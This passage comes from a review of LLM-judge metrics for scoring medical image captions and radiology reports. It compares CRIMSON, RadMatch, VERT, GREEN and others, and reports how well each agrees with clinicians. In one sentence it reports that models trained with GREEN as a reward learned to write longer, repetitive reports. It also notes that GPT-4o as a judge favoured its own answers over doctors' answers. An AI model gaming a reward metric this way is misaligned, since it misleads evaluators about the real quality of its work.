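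A score of 0 is what a standard normal report would get for an abnormal X-ray. Baharoon and colleagues chose this baseline because a radiologist can use the normal report as a template and add the abnormal findings. A report that scores below 0 would probably take more work to correct than the template.

The weights are a matter of judgement, and some of their results are debatable. Because the penalty for a wrong detail is always 0.5, a finding reported on the wrong side keeps two thirds of its credit if it is urgent, half if it is actionable, and a third if it is neither. A tension pneumothorax on the wrong side therefore keeps the largest share, even though doctors treat it by inserting a needle or tube into the affected side. The urgent finding still loses the most credit in absolute terms, 0.33 against 0.17 for a finding that is neither urgent nor actionable.

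Leaving out normal findings also has a drawback. CRIMSON gives a report no credit for saying "no pneumothorax", even if the doctor ordered the X-ray to look for one.

### RadMatch: matching findings before grading them

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) keeps the normal findings and splits the work into separate steps so a person can trace each error back to the text.

First, the judge extracts the findings from each text without access to the other. It labels each finding as normal or abnormal and records which side of the body it is on, any measurements, any change since an earlier image, and one of four levels of significance: critical, urgent, notable or routine. The level of a normal finding depends on the question it answers. For example, "no pulmonary embolism" is critical in a scan ordered to rule out a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries).

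Second, the judge groups findings that concern the same abnormality in the same organ, even if they disagree. "Moderate pulmonary oedema" (fluid in the lungs) and "no pulmonary oedema" go together, so the contradiction counts as one error instead of a false finding plus an omission. A left-sided and a right-sided effusion also go together. Software checks that every finding is in a group or on the list of unmatched findings, and prompts the judge again if one is missing.

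Third, fixed rules and the judge compare each group on ten attributes, including location, side, severity, diagnosis and certainty. A difference is major if it would change the patient's care. A matched finding with only minor differences counts as partly correct and adds no error. The main score is simply

sER = number of errors whose level is critical, urgent or notable

Lower scores are better. If the two texts give a finding different levels of significance, the error gets the higher level. Denying an urgent finding is therefore an urgent error, even though the denial alone would be routine.

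Corbière and colleagues illustrate this with a scan for a suspected embolism. The generated report contains three significant errors: it omits "no pulmonary embolism", rules out the oedema described in the reference text, and adds a pneumonia. It calls an effusion small where the reference text has moderate effusions on both sides, which is a minor difference. It also describes wear in the spine as getting worse, while the reference text calls it stable. This error is routine, so it counts only in a second score that includes every error.

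Captions A, B and C each have one significant error if the effusion and the mass are at least notable. Their scores are equal, but the stored records show that the errors are a wrong side, a missed effusion and an unsupported mass. A study that reported only the count would omit these differences.

RadMatch's rules also cover findings where only one text gives the side, a case that RAGAS leaves to its judge. If the reference text has "small left pleural effusion" and the caption has only "pleural effusion", RadMatch treats the missing side as a major difference and penalizes it as much as the wrong side. This is strict, since a vague caption is less likely to mislead a reader than a wrong one. If only the caption gives a side, RadMatch counts no error.

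RadMatch counts an abnormality in a caption as an error if the reference text doesn't mention it. It would therefore penalize a caption for correctly mentioning a long-standing enlarged heart that the radiologist had left out of the reference. RadMatch doesn't penalize extra normal statements or the omission of routine ones, because radiologists differ in how many they include.

This structure may not make the count more accurate. When Corbière and colleagues asked the same judge to count significant errors in a single step, its answers agreed with radiologists about as well as those from the longer procedure. The benefit of the longer procedure is that people can inspect and correct the individual decisions.

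### VERT: letting the judge choose the score

*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERT, whose prompt is nearly identical to GREEN's. The judge lists significant and insignificant errors in the same six categories, but then also writes an overall accuracy score between 0.00 and 1.00, "given" the number of errors. No formula connects the errors to the score.

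Bologna and colleagues compared this with two more prescriptive prompts. One told the judge to calculate

score = M / (M + 2S + 0.5I)

where M is the number of matched findings, S the number of significant errors and I the number of insignificant ones. The other gave a scale on which, for example, one significant error that affects the interpretation puts a report between 0.50 and 0.74. VERT's freely chosen scores agreed with experts better than the formula in every comparison, and better than the scale in all but one, where the two were nearly equal.

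The formula may have done badly partly because its instructions were inconsistent. They require the side to be the same for two findings to match, yet they also list a wrong side as an error in a matched finding. Caption A would score 2/(2 + 2), or 0.50, if the judge counted one location error, but 2/(2 + 4), or 0.33, if the judge counted a false finding and an omission.

Nobody can calculate VERT's scores for captions A, B and C by hand. The judge might well give A and B different scores even though each has one significant error, perhaps because it treats an omission as more dangerous. That flexibility could explain VERT's better agreement with experts, who also don't use a formula. But a researcher who disagrees with a score of 0.72 can't find out how much each error affected it.

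Adding examples to the prompt can reintroduce a scoring formula. In some of the examples that Bologna and colleagues tested, the score was 1 minus 0.15 for each significant error. This suits reports with several errors, but a skin caption whose only claim is wrong would still score 0.85.

### The captions side by side

The table shows the results when GREEN counts one location error in caption A and CRIMSON weights the effusion and the mass at 0.5 each.

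| Metric | Caption A: effusion on the wrong side | Caption B: effusion left out | Caption C: invented mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS faithfulness | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| RAGAS correctness | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| RadFact precision | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| RadFact recall | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| GREEN | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| CRIMSON | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| RadMatch significant errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |

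Caption A comes last or joint last on every RAGAS, RadFact and GREEN score, and first on CRIMSON. These metrics reflect different views of what a caption is for. CRIMSON gives partial credit for a finding with a wrong detail because the finding still draws a radiologist's attention to the abnormality. This makes sense if a radiologist will check the draft caption against the image.

It would also suit the MedGemma captions, which served as search queries for clinical guidelines. Queries about right-sided and left-sided effusions would probably retrieve the same guideline, while caption B would retrieve nothing about effusions. If a caption went straight to a doctor who was about to drain the fluid, naming the wrong side would be a much more serious error.

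### Ratios and counts

RAGAS, RadFact and GREEN divide by the number of claims or findings, so a caption with a serious error can still score well if it also contains many correct but unimportant statements. GREEN gives 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, to the earlier caption with nine correct claims about normal anatomy and one invented tumour, if the normal claims match the reference text. Separating significant errors from insignificant ones doesn't prevent this, because the normal findings still count as matches. RadMatch reports one significant error regardless of how many normal findings the caption includes. CRIMSON gives the caption −0.33 if the tumour has a weight of 0.5 and the reference text is normal.

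A model can exploit this weakness if developers use the metric as a reward in training. Corbière and colleagues cite a study in which using GREEN this way rewarded reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly because of repetition.

Counting errors also reduces the problem of uneven splitting. If a judge splits "frontal chest radiograph" into three correct claims instead of one, the proportion of correct claims rises but the number of errors stays the same. But splitting one wrong claim into several wrong ones still raises the error count.

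Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, combine a count with RadFact's two-way check. Their judge, Jev, gives three probabilities for each claim: that the other text supports it, contradicts it or doesn't address it. The score is

discrepancy = sum over generated claims of [P(contradicted) + P(not addressed)] + sum over reference claims of P(not addressed)

A doubtful case therefore adds a fraction of an error instead of 0 or 1. The second sum leaves out contradictions because the first already counts them, but some errors can still be counted twice. The same error adds about 1 if Jev judges that caption A contradicts the left-sided effusion, but about 2 if it judges that caption A doesn't address the left side at all.

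A count's main drawback is that it depends on how much there is to describe. A long CT report has more opportunities for error than a caption, and Huang, Yang and colleagues found that the number of findings in both texts predicts experts' error counts to some extent. Dividing the discrepancy by the number of claims removes some of this effect but brings back the problems of a ratio.

As a different remedy, Corbière and colleagues suggest stating how many errors a fixed normal report would get on the same images. The normal report averaged 0.38 significant errors on a collection of mostly normal chest X-rays and 5.34 on a collection of abdominal CT scans, so an average of two errors would be poor on the first collection and very good on the second. In their tests of CT models, 38 of 41 results were statistically worse than the normal report. One model described a hysterectomy in 84% of the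 abdominal scans, and in 86% of those whose reference text mentioned a prostate. For captions, the equivalent would be a fixed text for each type of image, such as "Normal retinal photograph".

The better choice also depends on whether experts were asked for error counts or overall grades. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, Bologna and colleagues found that a plain error count correlated better than VERT's score with experts' error counts (a Kendall's tau of 0.56 against 0.37), but worse with experts' overall grades (0.20 against 0.45).

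### General judges and trained judges

RadMatch and VERT use general language models, which researchers can replace without training a new one. GREEN uses a model with 7 billion parameters that Ostmeier and colleagues trained on medical text and then on GPT-4's assessments of 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports. To get a wide range of errors, they paired reports at random and by similar wording, removed and shuffled sentences, altered individual findings, and had a model write new reports from the images.

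*CREPE* (Cho, Jang and colleagues, 2025) uses an even more specialised judge, built on a BERT-type language model, that directly predicts the number of errors in each category.

Trained judges are usually smaller, so a hospital can run them on its own computers without sending reports to an outside company. They can also be fast. A model that Bologna and colleagues trained scored their 444 test reports in 36 seconds, while Claude Opus 4.6 took about 22 minutes. Researchers also keep a copy of the model, so a company's updates won't change the scores. Some general models offer the same privacy and stability, including RadMatch's usual judge, Gemma 4 31B, which runs on two consumer graphics cards.

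A trained judge can fail when the text differs from its training data. In a small test on 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports, with about nine significant errors per pair, GREEN's count was off by 5.3 on average. Further training on reports from other kinds of scan reduced this to 3.1, still about a third of the errors. The fast model from Bologna and colleagues had a tau of 0.58 on data like its training set, but only 0.19 on a different set of chest X-ray reports.

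A judge trained on chest X-rays is therefore a risky choice for scoring captions of skin or retinal images. A general judge is a safer starting point, especially if there are no expert-graded captions to train on, but it must be capable enough for the procedure. MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, often failed RadMatch's check that every finding had been accounted for.

### From chest X-rays to skin, retina and pathology

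The papers that introduced these metrics tested them on radiology reports, mostly of chest X-rays. None tested them on captions of skin photographs, retinal photographs or pathology slides. Studies of any kind of image should still be able to use the same general methods, which are to check support in both directions, match findings before counting errors, and separate harmful errors from trivial ones.

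RadFact's rule about visible findings would be particularly useful. For example, it would drop the patient's age and inherited syndrome from the ROCOv2 caption of a pelvic X-ray, so a model wouldn't lose points for failing to guess them. The prompt would have to name the right type of image and give examples of what a reader can see in it.

RadFact's rule against interpretation would need to change, because in these fields the interpretation is often the main point of the caption. For example, two captions might both describe an "irregular, dark brown lesion", but one adds "suggestive of melanoma" and the other "suggestive of a benign mole". Under the current rule, the judge could reduce both to the same description and give them the same score.

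Metrics also penalize a wrong diagnosis differently. If a caption says melanoma and the reference says mole, RAGAS and GREEN may count melanoma as a false finding and the mole as a missing one, although GREEN has no category for a wrong diagnosis and its judge could classify the error differently. RadMatch is designed to match the two findings, because they concern the same lesion, and record one major error in the diagnosis. Its approach seems better suited to skin and pathology captions, which often describe a single abnormality that must be identified.

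Two of GREEN's six error categories concern comparisons with earlier images, so they would rarely apply to captions, most of which describe a single image. They could still apply when a model writes "unchanged" after seeing only one image.

The rules for significance are the hardest part to transfer. CRIMSON's guide treats a difference of more than 2 mm as significant for a lung nodule smaller than 6 mm, and RadMatch has similar thresholds for several kinds of lesion. These thresholds have no obvious meaning for a retinal photograph, where a better rule might depend on whether the caption gives the right grade of diabetic retinopathy and whether a wrong grade would change when the patient needs treatment. For a pathology slide, the important details could include a tumour's grade and whether the tumour reaches the edge of the removed tissue. Specialists in each field would have to write these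 rules.

The side of the body also needs separate treatment. In a retinal caption, confusing the left eye with the right is a serious error. But a close-up photograph of a mole may not show which arm it is on. RadMatch counts a missing side as a major difference, so it would then penalise a caption for omitting information that isn't in the image.

Even radiologists who work with the same kind of scan disagree about significance. Corbière and colleagues used a language model to add errors to CT reports. All the errors were intended to be significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of those they found as significant. Metrics that weigh errors by context are also harder to apply to public caption collections, which may not include the patient's age or the reason for the image. Without these details, the judge has to guess what would matter for the patient or use the same weights for everyone.

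Finally, each decision by the judge has a larger effect on the score when captions are short. If the reference text is just "A giant retroperitoneal tumor", GREEN gives 0 both to a caption that puts a giant tumour in the liver and to one that describes a normal abdomen, because neither has a matched finding. CRIMSON and RadMatch could in principle distinguish these captions, but CRIMSON's scores would reflect the difference only if the judge treated the two tumours as the same finding, and RadMatch matches findings only if they are in the same organ. A study of short captions should therefore publish the types of error along with the average score, because many different mistakes can lead to the same number.

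## How closely do LLM judges agree with clinicians on medical images?

GREEN ranks caption C first and CRIMSON ranks caption A first, and no formula can settle which of them is right. Researchers can instead have clinicians mark a set of machine-written texts, then check whether a metric puts the texts in the same order. They usually report the result as Kendall's tau, which considers every possible pair of texts:

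tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means that the metric and the clinicians order 80% of the pairs the same way. Guessing would match the clinicians on 50% of the pairs on average, which is a tau of 0.

### Three sets of marked reports

ReXVal is the most widely used of these datasets. It has 200 pairs of chest X-ray reports built on 50 reference reports, and BERTScore's tau of 0.51 with six radiologists' error counts comes from it. The radiologists sorted the errors into the six categories that GREEN also uses. Bologna and colleagues point out that 50 reports are a narrow basis for a whole field and that other researchers have questioned the dataset's reliability. FineRadScore and CRIMSON both did very well on ReXVal, but when Bologna and colleagues tried them on two other datasets with three judge models, CRIMSON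 did worse than GREEN in all six comparisons and FineRadScore did worse in five.

RadEvalX has 100 reference reports, each paired with one report from the same report-writing model. The sample has 80 abnormal and 20 normal reports. Of the 100 generated texts, 78 are distinct, so the model often wrote the same report for different patients. Two radiologists agreed on the number of significant and insignificant errors in each generated report. They used eight error categories, including two for uncertainty that the model had added or left out.

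RadEvalExpert is larger, with 624 pairs from 208 studies, where a study is one patient's examination. Each reference text is paired with three machine-written reports, so researchers can also compare reports on the same images. The dataset draws on three collections of chest X-rays and covers both Findings and Impression sections. Bologna and colleagues used 444 pairs from 148 studies, apparently the Findings part.

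We can't expect a metric to match a radiologist's counts much more closely than another radiologist's counts would. RadEvalX can't be used to measure how closely radiologists match each other, because its two radiologists settled on their counts together.

### Agreement on the number of errors

In September 2026, Huang and colleagues compared Jev, the judge that gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, with many other metrics on both newer datasets. The table shows each metric's tau with the experts' error counts. RadCliQ combines several older metrics to predict such counts. The entailment classifier is a small open model used in place of Jev, with the same claims and scoring formula. "Number of findings" adds up the findings in the two texts without checking them.

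| Metric | RadEvalX, all errors | RadEvalX, significant errors | RadEvalExpert, all errors | RadEvalExpert, significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadMatch | 0.580 | 0.491 | – | – |
| Jev | 0.573 | 0.346 | 0.398 | 0.352 |
| RadFact | 0.477 | 0.398 | – | – |
| GREEN | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.180 | 0.193 |
| RadCliQ | 0.375 | 0.277 | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.337 | 0.162 | 0.323 | 0.276 |
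| Number of findings | 0.288 | 0.123 | 0.261 | 0.209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.227 | 0.129 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| BERTScore | 0.107 | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.039 |

Huang and colleagues ran RadMatch and RadFact on only 200 of the RadEvalExpert pairs, so those results need a separate comparison:

| Metric, on the same 200 pairs | All errors | Significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| RadMatch | 0.453 | 0.485 |
| Jev | 0.322 | 0.259 |
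| Entailment classifier | 0.294 | 0.230 |
| RadFact | 0.151 | 0.186 |

RadMatch has the best record here, especially on significant errors. On RadEvalX, its lead over Jev is negligible for all errors but probably real for significant ones, although the 95% confidence interval only just excludes zero. On the 200 pairs from RadEvalExpert, it is clearly ahead on both. RadMatch's main score counts only the errors it classifies as important, which seems to work. Jev's score doesn't take importance into account. When Huang and colleagues weighted a version of it by clinical significance, its tau for significant errors rose from 0.343 to 0.396, which could be chance, while its tau for all errors fell by 0.129.

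Many of the other gaps on RadEvalX are uncertain because 100 pairs is a small sample. Jev's 0.573 has an interval from 0.47 to 0.66, and its lead over GREEN could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues ran RadFact and RadMatch with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of the original judges, so other judges might give different results.

The choice of dataset affects agreement with clinicians about as much as the choice of metric. GREEN's tau falls from 0.448 on the first dataset to 0.180 on the second, and BERTScore's falls from 0.51 on ReXVal to 0.107 and 0.034 on these two. A metric's correlation in one study is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will perform on new reports, and a worse one for captions of retinal photographs.

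A metric can also be repeatable without being accurate. Huang and colleagues scored 50 RadEvalExpert pairs five times. GREEN gave identical scores every time, but its average tau with the experts was only 0.221. RadMatch at its default temperature of 1 gave the same score in all five runs for just 10% of the pairs, yet its average tau with the experts was 0.400. Lowering the temperature to 0 raised these figures to 82% and 0.468. Jev's scores always varied slightly, but it ranked the reports in almost the same order each time, with a typical tau of 0.99 between runs. The comparison slightly favors Jev, because Huang and colleagues kept its split into claims fixed but reran the other metrics in full.

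### Why longer reports inflate the correlation

Suppose a model gets one finding in five wrong, whatever the image shows. A report with 5 findings will have about one error, and a report with 20 will have about four. A metric that only measured length would correctly rank these two reports by number of errors without detecting any of them.

This explains how the number of findings can reach a tau of 0.288 on RadEvalX and 0.261 on RadEvalExpert. On RadEvalExpert, that count agreed with the experts better than GREEN, RadCliQ, RadGraph F1 and BERTScore did. Jev beat it by 0.285 on RadEvalX and 0.137 on RadEvalExpert, and neither lead is likely to be due to chance. These leads are better evidence that Jev recognises errors than its full correlations are, but subtracting one tau from another doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from length.

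The scoring formula determines how much a metric benefits from length. For the 200 RadEvalExpert pairs, Huang and colleagues combined the judgments of a longer version of Jev, which asks seven questions per claim, in two ways. Adding up the discrepancies gave a tau of 0.320. Turning the same judgments into an F1, which divides by the number of claims, gave 0.111. The same change lowered the entailment classifier's tau from 0.294 to 0.082. RadFact's score is also an F1, so its tau of 0.151 on those pairs may partly reflect the formula.

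A ratio can do as well or better. On RadEvalX, the longer version of Jev did about equally well with either formula for all errors (0.582 and 0.561), and for significant errors the F1 had the higher tau (0.429 against 0.343).

Length can help a hospital identify which reports need the most correction, but it's much less useful for judging whether one model's captions are more accurate than another's. A caption dataset that ranges from "A giant retroperitoneal tumor" to paragraphs about a pelvic X-ray could inflate correlations in the same way.

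### Does a better model or prompt help?

Bologna and colleagues tested ten language models as judges on 444 passages from RaTE-Eval, a dataset that covers nine types of imaging. Experts had given each passage an overall score from 0 to 5 instead of counting its errors. Some of the results were:

| Judge | Tau with GREEN's prompt | Tau with VERT's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.449 | 0.463 |
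| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.432 | 0.453 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.427 | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.420 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.344 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5 | 0.333 | 0.409 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.285 | 0.209 |

Newer models weren't always better judges. GPT-4.1 mini, a small and much older model, equalled GPT-5.6 Sol with VERT's prompt and beat GPT-5 with both prompts. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. With GREEN's prompt, Claude Opus's tau was 0.449 at low reasoning effort and 0.200 at high effort. Bologna and colleagues don't establish why. A judge that reasons for longer may find more small discrepancies that the experts ignored, but this is a guess.

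VERT, which lets the judge choose the overall score, did better than GREEN for every judge in the table except Qwen3 30B. VERT also did better on reports that Bologna and colleagues had set aside while choosing the prompt. With GPT-4.1 mini, it led GREEN by 0.494 to 0.407 on the set-aside half of RaTE-Eval and by 0.358 to 0.323 on the set-aside half of the RadEvalExpert reports. Rewording, reordering or shortening VERT's prompt changed tau by at most about 0.01.

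Adding ten examples of scored reports raised GPT-4.1 mini's tau from 0.445 to about 0.49 on RaTE-Eval. On RadEvalExpert, ten random examples from the same dataset raised tau from 0.359 to 0.405, but ten from RaTE-Eval lowered it slightly. Combining the scores and error counts of three large models, with weights fitted to 500 expert-scored passages, gave a tau of 0.509 on RaTE-Eval, a modest gain over Claude Opus alone.

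Agreement also varied by type of scan. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, VERT's tau was 0.56 for ordinary CT, 0.53 for X-rays and 0.46 for MRI, but 0.36 for CT angiography, which shows blood vessels.

These figures look less impressive beside those of an older metric, BERTScore. Bologna and colleagues left out word-based metrics because earlier studies had found them weaker, but Huang and colleagues tested BERTScore on 370 RaTE-Eval passages, where it scored 0.474, against 0.424 for Jev. The two studies used different numbers of passages, so BERTScore's result isn't directly comparable with Claude Opus's 0.463. BERTScore was also nearly useless for predicting error counts on RadEvalExpert. Experts' overall scores may reflect wording and completeness as well as errors, so a good match with them isn't strong evidence that a metric checks facts.

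### Skin and wound images

The best evidence outside radiology comes from answers to patients' questions. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) collected 16,041 expert judgments of answers in English and Chinese. Two of its datasets pair patients' questions with photographs of skin conditions or wounds. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat wrote the answers. Two dermatologists rated the English answers about skin, and a surgeon and an emergency doctor rated those about wounds. Each answer got 0, 0.5 or 1 on several criteria, including overall quality.

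One person with medical training but no residency rated the Chinese answers for factual consistency with the doctors' reference answers. The LLM judges received the patient's question and those reference answers but not the photographs.

| Metric | Skin, English | Wounds, English | Skin, Chinese | Wounds, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
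| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| BLEURT | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| BERTScore | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.01 |

The figures are Kendall's tau with the overall ratings for English and the consistency ratings for Chinese. BLEURT is an older metric that uses a model trained to imitate human ratings. The LLM judges had a clear lead on wounds but a much smaller one on skin, where BLEURT did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 in English. Yim and colleagues suggest that the older metrics did well on some Chinese answers because those answers were short. This is relevant to captions because many are only a few words long.

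LLM judges seem to agree with clinicians less on omissions than on factual errors. On English skin answers, the three large LLM judges' grades had a tau of 0.16 to 0.22 with the dermatologists' ratings of completeness, compared with 0.32 to 0.39 for factual accuracy. However, the judges gave a single grade covering both qualities, so this doesn't show how they would do if asked about completeness alone.

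With three reference answers instead of one, GPT-4o's agreement with clinicians (tau) rose from 0.295 to 0.365 on wounds but fell from 0.404 to 0.363 on skin. Yim and colleagues think the skin references may have varied too much. If three dermatologists name three different rashes, a judge can find support for an answer naming almost any of them.

All these judges are old models by now, but a later competition on the same kinds of questions produced fairly similar results. ClinicalNLP (2026), a workshop on medical language processing, ran MEDIQA-EVAL, in which teams predicted experts' ratings of overall quality, factual accuracy and completeness. The entry by Peng, E and colleagues (2026) came first among 41 teams with a correlation of 0.481. It combined prompted language models, models trained on ratings, and retrieved material. Model-based judges again did better than the older metrics,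 and they did worse on Chinese than on English.

Correlations from the competition may be unreliable, since Hao and Liu (2026) describe severely skewed ratings and unstable correlations in *MedAware at MEDIQA-EVAL 2026*. For example, if experts give 95 of 100 answers the top rating, the correlation depends almost entirely on where a judge places the other five.

MORQA and MEDIQA-EVAL tested answers rather than captions. The answers include advice on treatment, and bad advice may be easier for an LLM judge to detect than a wrong description of a lesion's border.

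### Choosing the better of two captions

A researcher with two captions of the same image wants to know which is better, but most of the correlations above don't measure how well a metric can tell. They also compare reports on different patients, so a metric can score well just by recognising the harder cases, as in Brabant's telecoms test.

Huang and colleagues measured the narrower skill using RadEvalExpert's three reports per study. Their score is the number of comparisons in which the metric ordered the reports as the experts did, minus the number in which it reversed them, divided by all comparisons, including ties. Jev scored 0.205 over 624 comparisons, and the number of findings scored 0.101. If there were no ties, 0.205 would mean agreeing with the experts in about 60% of comparisons.

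RadMatch's advantage disappeared in this test. In the 69 comparisons available for both metrics, RadMatch scored 0.043, or three more right answers than wrong ones, while Jev scored 0.246. The difference could be due to chance. RadMatch may also have scored lower because it counts errors in whole numbers, so two reports can easily tie.

The best judge in MORQA did only a little better. For each question, Yim and colleagues compared two models' answers and checked whether a metric predicted the doctors' verdict of win, loss or tie. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right for 62% of the English skin comparisons and 64% of the wound comparisons. Random guessing among the three outcomes would be right about a third of the time.

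Short texts may be even harder to judge. Impressions are usually the shortest part of a radiology report, so they resemble captions in length. On RadEvalExpert's 180 Impression pairs, the longer version of Jev had a tau of 0.26, compared with 0.43 on Findings. GREEN's tau on Impressions was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Impressions also contain more interpretation, so length may not be the cause. But on current evidence, a judge's choice between two captions of one image is a weak sign of which is better, especially when their scores are close.

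### Choosing the better captioning model

Averaging over many images helps if the judge's mistakes are random. Suppose clinicians would prefer model X's caption on 60% of images and model Y's on the rest, and the judge agrees with them 60% of the time. The judge will then prefer X's caption on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of images. The chance that it prefers X's captions more often than Y's is only about 71% with 200 test images, but about 96% with 2,000. MedGemma's test set had 168 images, split among three fields.

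More images don't correct a judge that consistently favours one model's style. Yim and colleagues found an example when they had GPT-4o score one doctor's answer about each wound against two other doctors' answers, and its own answers against all three. In English, GPT-4o gave the doctors' answers an average of 0.55 and its own 0.61. Human experts had the opposite preference, with acceptance scores of 0.98 for the doctors' answers and 0.86 for GPT-4o's. The same disagreement appeared in Chinese, where the judge's scores were 0.66 for the doctors and 0.78 for GPT-4o, and the experts' were 0.98 and 0.66.

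The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4o's answers had three chances to match a reference and the doctors' had two. GPT-4o may also have favoured its own writing. But BLEU and ROUGE-L also gave GPT-4o's answers higher scores, so self-preference can't fully explain the result. Fluent, typical answers may resemble the references more than an individual doctor's terse answer does.

The size of a judge's errors can also depend on which model it is judging. Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges the Judge?* that judges' agreement with experts on French medical question answering depended on which model had written the answer. A judge validated on one captioning model may therefore be less accurate on another. Judges can probably detect a large difference between two models over many images if the models write in a similar style and at similar length. There is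 much less reason to trust them when two models are close in quality, or when a model is compared with a clinician.

### Finding a particular error

A judge can rank reports fairly well and still miscount their errors. In the highest-scoring tenth of RadEvalX reports, the longer version of Jev estimated an average of 8.5 errors, while radiologists had counted 5.3. Bologna and colleagues found that most judges counted too many significant errors in reports where experts had found fewer than six, and too few where experts had found more. A judge that gave every report a count of six would produce the same pattern. Captions are usually too short to contain six errors, so judges are probably more likely to overcount errors in them than to undercount.

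Agreement also depended on the kind of error. On the RadEvalExpert reports, the judges' counts of false findings and of missing findings correlated with the experts' counts at a tau of 0.52 to 0.59. For rarer kinds of error, such as wrong locations and wrong severity, tau was 0.26 to 0.47. Caption A's right-sided effusion is a location error, one of the kinds on which judges are less dependable.

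The most favourable result comes from a simpler task, in *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (Verdone, Cardall and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o reviewed 100 breast imaging reports that residents (trainee radiologists) had drafted in routine practice. For each report, it answered three yes-or-no questions. Did the draft omit or add an important finding compared with the senior radiologist's final version? Did it misuse or leave out standard descriptive terms? Did its diagnostic category fail to match its own description? Four senior radiologists and four residents answered the same questions without seeing GPT-4o's answers.

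| Type of error | GPT-4o's agreement with the senior radiologists' majority | Kappa | Agreement among the eight readers (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 90.5% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Descriptions | 78.3% | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Diagnoses | 90.4% | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, like kappa, but can measure agreement among more than two readers. The readers often disagreed with each other about descriptions and diagnoses, so no judge could have matched all of them. GPT-4o's kappas also look slightly better next to the alphas because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's.

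Verdone and colleagues therefore replaced each reader in turn with GPT-4o and recalculated alpha. On average, it changed by −0.004 for findings, −0.013 for descriptions and +0.002 for diagnoses, and none of these changes was statistically significant. This test is less sensitive than it looks, because replacing one of eight readers affects only seven of the 28 pairs. A drop of 0.013 thus means that GPT-4o's agreement with the other readers was about 0.05 lower than a typical reader's, or four times the drop in alpha, which is still a small gap.

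This is far better than the kappas of −0.01 to 0.30 that GPT-4o mini achieved on individual claims in the test of ragR, but the tasks were very different. GPT-4o had definitions of the standard terms and 15 worked examples, and Verdone and colleagues had removed drafts that were nearly identical to the final report. It also only had to decide whether a report contained a type of error, so it could be right about the report but wrong about the error. Some readers described this problem in their comments. In about a fifth of the comments that Verdone and colleagues analysed, readers complained that GPT-4o had confused the types of error, often by treating a problem with a finding as a problem with its description.

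## Which factual errors do the scores miss?

A judge that detects every invented finding but misses half of the omissions may still rank reports fairly well. Researchers can reveal such weaknesses by introducing known errors into correct reports and counting how many the judge detects.

### Planting known errors

In *ReXErr*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consulted three radiologists and drew up 12 categories of error, including false findings, changed severity and typos. For each chest X-ray report, their program picked three categories, skipping any that didn't apply, such as a changed measurement in a report without measurements. They then instructed GPT-4o to put an error in as many sentences as possible and not to reword anything else. In one example, "Severe acute pulmonary edema" became "No pulmonary edema". Finally, Llama 3.1 labelled each sentence correct, wrong or neutral.

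Planting errors in reports can produce hundreds of examples of one kind of error, and the researchers know the answers in advance. But the errors can be unrealistic. A clinician who reviewed 100 of the altered reports found 17 implausible. *CorBenchX* (2025) objects that real reports don't all contain exactly three errors, and that planted errors may contradict the rest of the report. In one example from Rao and colleagues, the Findings put a breathing tube 4.3 mm above the point where the windpipe divides, while the Impression still has the correct 4.3 cm.

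Attempts to plant an error can also fail. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a report unchanged, with a note that the error it had tried to add was actually a correct catheter position.

Radiologists don't find every planted error either. Corbière and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write three versions of each of 100 CT reports, with up to seven planted errors per version. Radiologists who compared these with the originals recorded, on average, 70 to 84% as many errors as planned. They may have overlooked some and considered others too minor to count. So a judge that misses one planted error in six is not obviously worse than a radiologist.

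### What RAGAS can register in principle

The table assumes that the study uses the reference text as the context too, as Lee and colleagues did with MedGemma.

| Error | Reference text | Caption | Faithfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Left pleural effusion. Normal heart size. | Normal heart size. | No | Yes |
| False negation | Severe pulmonary oedema | No pulmonary oedema | Yes | Yes |
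| Wrong side or location | Left rib fractures | Right rib fractures | Yes, if the claim keeps the side | Yes, if both claims keep the side |
| Wrong severity | Mildly enlarged heart | Severely enlarged heart | Yes, if the claim keeps the severity | Yes, if both claims keep the severity |
| Wrong measurement | 3 cm mass | 8 cm mass | Yes, but with no rule for small differences | The same |
| Invented comparison | Left pleural effusion | Unchanged left pleural effusion | Yes, if the claim keeps "unchanged" | The same |
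| Lost uncertainty | Possible pneumonia | Pneumonia | Yes, if the judge is strict | The same |
| Added uncertainty | Pleural effusion | Possible pleural effusion | Probably not | Probably not |

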